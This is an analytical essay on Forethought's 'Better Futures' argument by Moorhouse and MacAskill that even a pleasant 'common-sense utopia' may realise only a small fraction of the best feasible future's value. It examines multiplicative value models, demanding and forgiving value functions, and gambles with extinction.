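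The result would depend heavily on the wording. Asking people which world they would rather be born into would favour the copies, because a life at 100 is better for them than one at 95 whatever the rest of the world is like. Asking which world is better to contemplate would favour variety. Caviola and colleagues also found that participants gave more weight to total welfare when told to reflect than when told to answer intuitively, so a preference for variety would count for more if it survived reflection. Thornley could consistently reject even a unanimous result, because a popular judgment can be mistaken. He would then have to explain why the intuition that a change must benefit someone deserves more trust than the intuition that endless copies are a loss.

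## How much value can a pleasant future lose?

If variety matters even when nobody experiences it, a future full of contented people could lack something important without any of them noticing, and it could fall short in other ways too. In Forethought's essay on eutopia, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future most people today would gladly accept might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

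### Common-sense utopia

The main example is a future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, living on Earth or beyond it as they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many groups and cultures to choose from. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

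The most obvious way a pleasant future could lose value is by being too small. If value grows with the number of good lives, a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times better than a flourishing solar system. Yet the people in the solar system would have no reason to complain, because a larger population wouldn't make them better off, and the people who might have lived elsewhere would never exist to complain.

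The length of lives could matter as well as their number. Suppose society runs most digital minds for a single pleasant task and then shuts them down, so that each has a lifetime welfare of 2. Each such life adds 2 to the world's value on the total view but subtracts 3 on a critical-level view with a threshold of 5. On that critical-level view, enough of these lives would make the whole future worse than extinction.

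People could also treat digital minds badly without causing them pain. If the law treated these minds as ordinary software, their owners might leave them far worse off than they could have been. Owning such a mind might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work, and switching it off might count as a death. But if digital minds had full voting rights, they could multiply until they outnumbered human voters. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might then consider almost everything worthwhile lost.

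A future built on a mistaken account of welfare could lose just as much value. An objective list theorist might find a universe of blissful machines nearly worthless, while a hedonist might regard a universe of friendship, art and achievement as a waste of resources. A future of very similar lives could look equally poor to anyone who values variety.

Decisions about who gets which parts of space could make many of these mistakes permanent. If the first to arrive can keep whatever they claim, a few people may end up with nearly everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, much of space may go to people who waste it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe untouched, which a totalist would think wastes almost all its value. Forethought concludes that there is often no safe option that is acceptable on most reasonable moral views.

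The essay also argues from history that serious flaws are easy to miss. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. The present also looks deeply flawed on many moral views. Cosmopolitans can point to the millions of children who die each year of preventable diseases, environmentalists to the loss of species, and religious believers to the spread of atheism. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare.

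These examples show that a society can overlook a grave wrong. They are weaker evidence about how much value it loses, because someone can strongly disapprove of a society and still think it at least half as good as it could be. For example, a conservative who deplores gambling and sex before marriage may still prefer a society that accepts both to a coin toss between a virtuous world and extinction.

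Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a psychological reason why utopia seems closer than it is. People often feel that one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, and once they have it, they want something else. A society that reached common-sense utopia might likewise discover how much better things could be. But this would happen only if the remaining flaws made people discontented, and many of the flaws above would not.

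### Multiplying the factors

A single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. For example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

Forethought's simple model has five factors. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and none affects the others. Since each factor averages ½, the average value of the future is

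(½)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

Three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. A future with the same score on every factor would need about 0.87 on each to be worth 0.5.

Elsewhere the essay puts the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, which has a value of about 0.64 in this model. The average future achieves about 5 per cent of that value, and about one future in 160 is mostly great by the same standard.

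The results change a great deal under other assumptions. In the second row of the table, the five factors always have the same score. In the other rows, the factors are independent but combine in different ways.

| How the factors combine | Average value | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent factors | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 0.08 per cent |
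| Product, identical factors | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.995 | 13 per cent |
| Lowest factor only | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 3 per cent |
| Fifth root of the product | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 27 per cent |
| Simple average | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 50 per cent |

If the factors are perfect substitutes, as in the last row, half of all futures are worth more than 0.5. The fifth root is more surprising, because it ranks guaranteed futures in exactly the same order as the product does. Both formulas make a future with no freedom worthless, and they differ only on gambles. Someone who accepts the product must prefer a 4 per cent chance of a perfect future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed future that scores 0.5 on every factor. Anyone who finds that preference absurd can use the fifth root instead and still believe that every factor is essential.

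Forethought uses two comparisons to support treating a future's value as a product of several factors. The first is that personal wealth roughly follows the distribution we would expect if many causes multiplied together. This shows that causes can multiply, but not that values do. The second is that a life going well in every way except for severe depression may be closer to an average life than to the best lives. This comparison is more relevant, but depression spoils the enjoyment of almost everything else, whereas a lack of variety might not.

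The factors could well be correlated, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about suffering too. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) notes the awkward implication that one decision-maker in charge of everything could produce a better expected future than many people who each decide a single issue, even if that decision-maker does somewhat worse on each issue. Suppose a ruler gets the same score on all five factors, anywhere from 0 to 0.75 with equal probability. The average score on each factor falls from 0.5 to 0.375, but the average value of the future rises from 0.03 to 0.04. MacAskill urges caution about this argument because centralised power has a terrible record.

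A bad ruler could also produce a future worse than extinction, which the model leaves out. A sensible way to include such futures is to let only one factor be negative, the balance of happiness over suffering, and treat the others as measures of scale, such as size and duration. If that balance is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, a third of futures are worse than extinction, and the average value falls by half to about 0.016. Letting every factor be negative doesn't work, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a future that scores −1 for both happiness and freedom and 1 for everything else would count as perfect.

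One critic calls it a major mistake to leave out negative futures, because giving humanity more power could do harm if the future is likely to be bad. Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill left these futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely. MacAskill would give suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness, but he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things.

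Another reader doubted that anyone could do much about a future this fragile. Perfecting one factor doubles the average value, which raises it from about 3 per cent to 6 per cent if there are five factors, but only from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 16 × 10⁻³¹ if there are a hundred. The reader concluded that far more is at stake if value is not fragile and a good society would get most things right, because preventing a disaster could then save nearly all of the future's value. MacAskill agreed about a hundred factors but thought five might be different. He suggested working on cases where society has got all but one factor right, or on changes that improve all the factors together.

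### Demanding and forgiving value functions

The product is only one possible formula, so Forethought also examines which value functions make a mostly-great future hard to reach. Suppose people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. A function is demanding ("fussy", in the essay) if few of the likely futures would then count as mostly great, and forgiving ("easygoing") if many would.

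Some value functions have no ceiling. The most plausible of these are linear in resources at large scales, so twice the resources can produce twice the value, as on the total view. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that filled all of these galaxies would fall far short of the possible value if it used its resources in an ordinary way and the best use was much better.

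A ceiling on value makes a common-sense utopia nearly as good as possible only if the ceiling is low and applies to humanity's own contribution. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe hardly changes how humanity's options compare.

The result then depends on how the function combines good and bad. It can limit the value of each separately and then subtract, or it can subtract first and limit the result. Let *x* be an amount of good, measured in star systems as good as common-sense utopia, and suppose the value of that good is

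f(x) = 4x ÷ (4x + 1),

with an equal amount of bad having the opposite value. The table compares three futures.

| Future | Linear view | Good and bad limited separately | Bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system and nothing else | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All 10²² systems settled, one of them bad | almost 1 | 0.2 | almost 1 |
| Half of the systems good, half bad, plus one more good one | 10⁻²² | almost 0 | 0.8 |

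In the second future, only one part in 10²² is bad. The same share of the world's roughly $400 trillion in wealth would be four millionths of a cent. But if good and bad have separate limits, that part removes most of the future's value. A civilisation that already had its one good star system would improve matters by settling the rest only if it created less than a sixteenth of a star system's worth of bad. Raising the ceiling would make the function less sensitive to small amounts of bad but also closer to linear, so common-sense utopia would no longer be near the maximum.

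Subtracting the bad first leads to lenient ratings, even for some futures that should be rated poorly. In the third future, half of the universe is terrible, yet one extra pleasant solar system raises the value from 0 to 0.8. Forethought calls this problem scale-tipping.

A floor on value would again make extra suffering count for little in worlds that are already terrible, but without one, extinction can look attractive. For instance, if the best future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst future −10,000, extinction is better than a gamble with a one-in-5,000 chance of the worst future and the best future otherwise.

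Limiting only humanity's contribution leads to another strange result. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Policy A adds 4 in either case, so the universe ends up worth 4 or 14. Policy B adds 15 in the first case and subtracts 5 in the second, so the universe ends up worth 15 or 5. Policy B is clearly better, since an even chance of 5 or 15 is better than an even chance of 4 or 14. But the function above gives policy A a score of 0.94 and policy B a score of about 0.02, because it measures only the difference humanity makes.

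One reader proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, which is a kind of variable-value view. Adding a happy solar system to a universe where joy and suffering are balanced would then hardly matter, because it would barely change the average. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale-tipping, but replied that the formula would still have to apply only to humanity's contribution, that it violates separability, and that it would probably make extinction look very good.

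The Saturation View is demanding in a different way, since a hundred billion people could cover only a tiny part of its landscape of experiences. But a single star system's worth of one kind of suffering would also cover only a tiny part, so it would reduce the future's value only slightly.

Forethought concludes that forgiving views are rare and implausible. It finds serious problems with them, but its classification doesn't show that the right view is probably demanding. Counting kinds of theory doesn't establish how likely each kind is to be true, and every demanding view in the list has serious problems too. The classification also leaves out views on which some futures are incomparable.

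### How much better is the best use of resources?

Linear views are demanding only if the best uses of resources are much better than ordinary ones. If most pleasant uses were nearly as good as the best, a civilisation could settle the galaxies, let everyone live as they liked and still achieve most of the possible value.

Suppose a civilisation spreads its resources at random over many possible uses, and the logarithm of value per unit of resources follows a bell curve across these uses. Suppose also that the best feasible future puts all its resources into a use at the 99.99th percentile.

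| Increase in value for each standard deviation | Share of the best feasible value achieved |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 52 per cent |
| 1.5 times | 24 per cent |
| 2 times | 10 per cent |
| 10 times | 0.3 per cent |

Even fairly small differences between uses lead to a large shortfall, but nobody has measured the differences. Forethought cites Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. Dostoevsky said much the same about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. Forethought admits that both were probably exaggerating. There is a small body of survey research, including one survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

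That survey relied on people's memories and compared only the extremes of their lives. Neither it nor the two writers can show how much value a unit of energy could produce in a mind that nobody has built. The better argument is that engineers could design an enormous range of minds, so it would be surprising if the first pleasant design they tried were nearly as good as the best.

The essay adds that uncertainty about the differences is enough to make the expected distribution very unequal. That is true if we hold the value of ordinary uses fixed. If the best use is equally likely to be twice as good as an ordinary one or a thousand times as good, it is 501 times as good on average. But if we instead fix the value of the best use at 1, an ordinary use is worth either 0.5 or 0.001, which averages about 0.25. Someone with this uncertainty could reasonably expect an ordinary future to achieve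 a quarter of the possible value, so uncertainty alone doesn't make the expected fraction tiny.

### Gambles with extinction

The low scores also depend on comparing pleasant futures with gambles that risk extinction. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, though most people would surely prefer the utopia.

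Part of this preference may have nothing to do with the value of the outcomes. As MacAskill points out, it may be wrong to take such risks with other people's lives even if the gamble is better, so we should ask which prospect to hope for rather than which to choose. People may also be thinking of their own deaths and those of their families. A fairer comparison would put the extinction several centuries away, though I suspect most people would still hope for the utopia.

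Attitudes to risk are harder to separate from value. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* considers decision theories that let someone prefer a guaranteed good to a gamble with higher expected utility. In one simple theory, a probability *p* of the best outcome has a weight of *p*². Someone who thinks a pleasant future is 30 per cent as good as the best one would then value it the same as a gamble with about a 55 per cent chance of the best, because 0.55² is about 0.3. Under Forethought's method, that future would score 0.55 and count as mostly great, even though the person thinks it lacks 70 per cent of the possible value.

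Under expected utility theory, which Forethought assumes, someone who prefers common-sense utopia to a coin toss between the best future and extinction can't also say that this utopia achieves only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Without that assumption, they can hold both views, but they need some other way to measure value.

Readers also questioned both ends of the scale. One pointed out that a violent extinction and an extinction after a billion happy years are not equally good. MacAskill agreed that the essay should have specified near-term extinction. The same reader asked whether the best 0.01 per cent of futures might be far better than the one the essay scores at 1. If they are, the scores understate how far pleasant futures fall short of the true maximum.

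### Whether to call it a loss

Even if the scores are right, "loss" may be the wrong word for the shortfall. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that calling a future 10⁻⁵ times as good as the best can make it sound barren. Our own world might score that low even with all its harm and pain removed. The joy, freedom and discovery in common-sense utopia would still be real, and could be far greater than all the good people have achieved so far.

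The word "loss" fits some shortfalls better than others. If people own a digital mind and give it a much worse life than it could have had, almost any moral view can recognise this as a loss for that mind. If a civilisation leaves a distant galaxy empty, nobody is worse off. A totalist will still regard the missing lives as a reason to have acted differently, but someone who sees nothing bad in failing to create happy people can accept that the galaxy could have contained a great deal of happiness and still deny that its emptiness is a loss. Most of the enormous ratios come from cases like the empty galaxy.

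### Acting without knowing the right value function

The size of the shortfall affects which problems deserve the most attention. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance that humanity avoids catastrophe this century and a future worth 10 per cent of the best if it does. The expected value of the future is then

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the expected value of the future from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. If surviving futures were already worth 80 per cent of the best, the two gains would be equal, at 0.16 each. MacAskill is much less sure that anyone can improve futures that are already good, so he considers the two aims about equally important.

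*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that an exclusive focus on avoiding existential catastrophe would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. The model with five independent factors doesn't have this pattern. About half of its futures are worth less than 0.01, and nearly all the rest are worth between 0.01 and 0.9. In that model, turning a poor future into a moderately good one would be a large improvement.

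One reader accepts that the best futures are a narrow target but doubts that society should aim for them. Forethought compares the best future to a small island, and the reader would rather improve the ship so that it keeps moving into better waters. Moorhouse replies in the discussion thread that asking what makes a great future more likely is meant only as a rule of thumb, since the policy with the best chance of a great future might be harmful, such as giving all power to one group and hoping for the best. He expects the two approaches to lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. But the reader, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, points out that the nearest improvement can sometimes lead away from the best outcome.

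Settling other stars could be a case like this. A civilisation unsure of the right value function could reserve one star system for common-sense utopia and lose almost nothing on any view, since even on a linear view the loss would be at most one part in 10²². But leaving the remaining stars empty would, on a linear view, give up nearly all the possible value. On the view that limits good and bad separately, settling them could raise the value from 0.8 to at most 1, while one bad star system among them could lower it to 0.2.

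The result of averaging the two views depends on how the civilisation scales them. Forethought thinks the fairest methods give views without a ceiling the most influence over choices between futures that are better than extinction, which would favour settling the stars eventually. But on all of the views, later settlement would be better if the civilisation first learned to build societies that almost never cause suffering. Settling before then could do great harm if small amounts of suffering matter as much as the separate limits imply.
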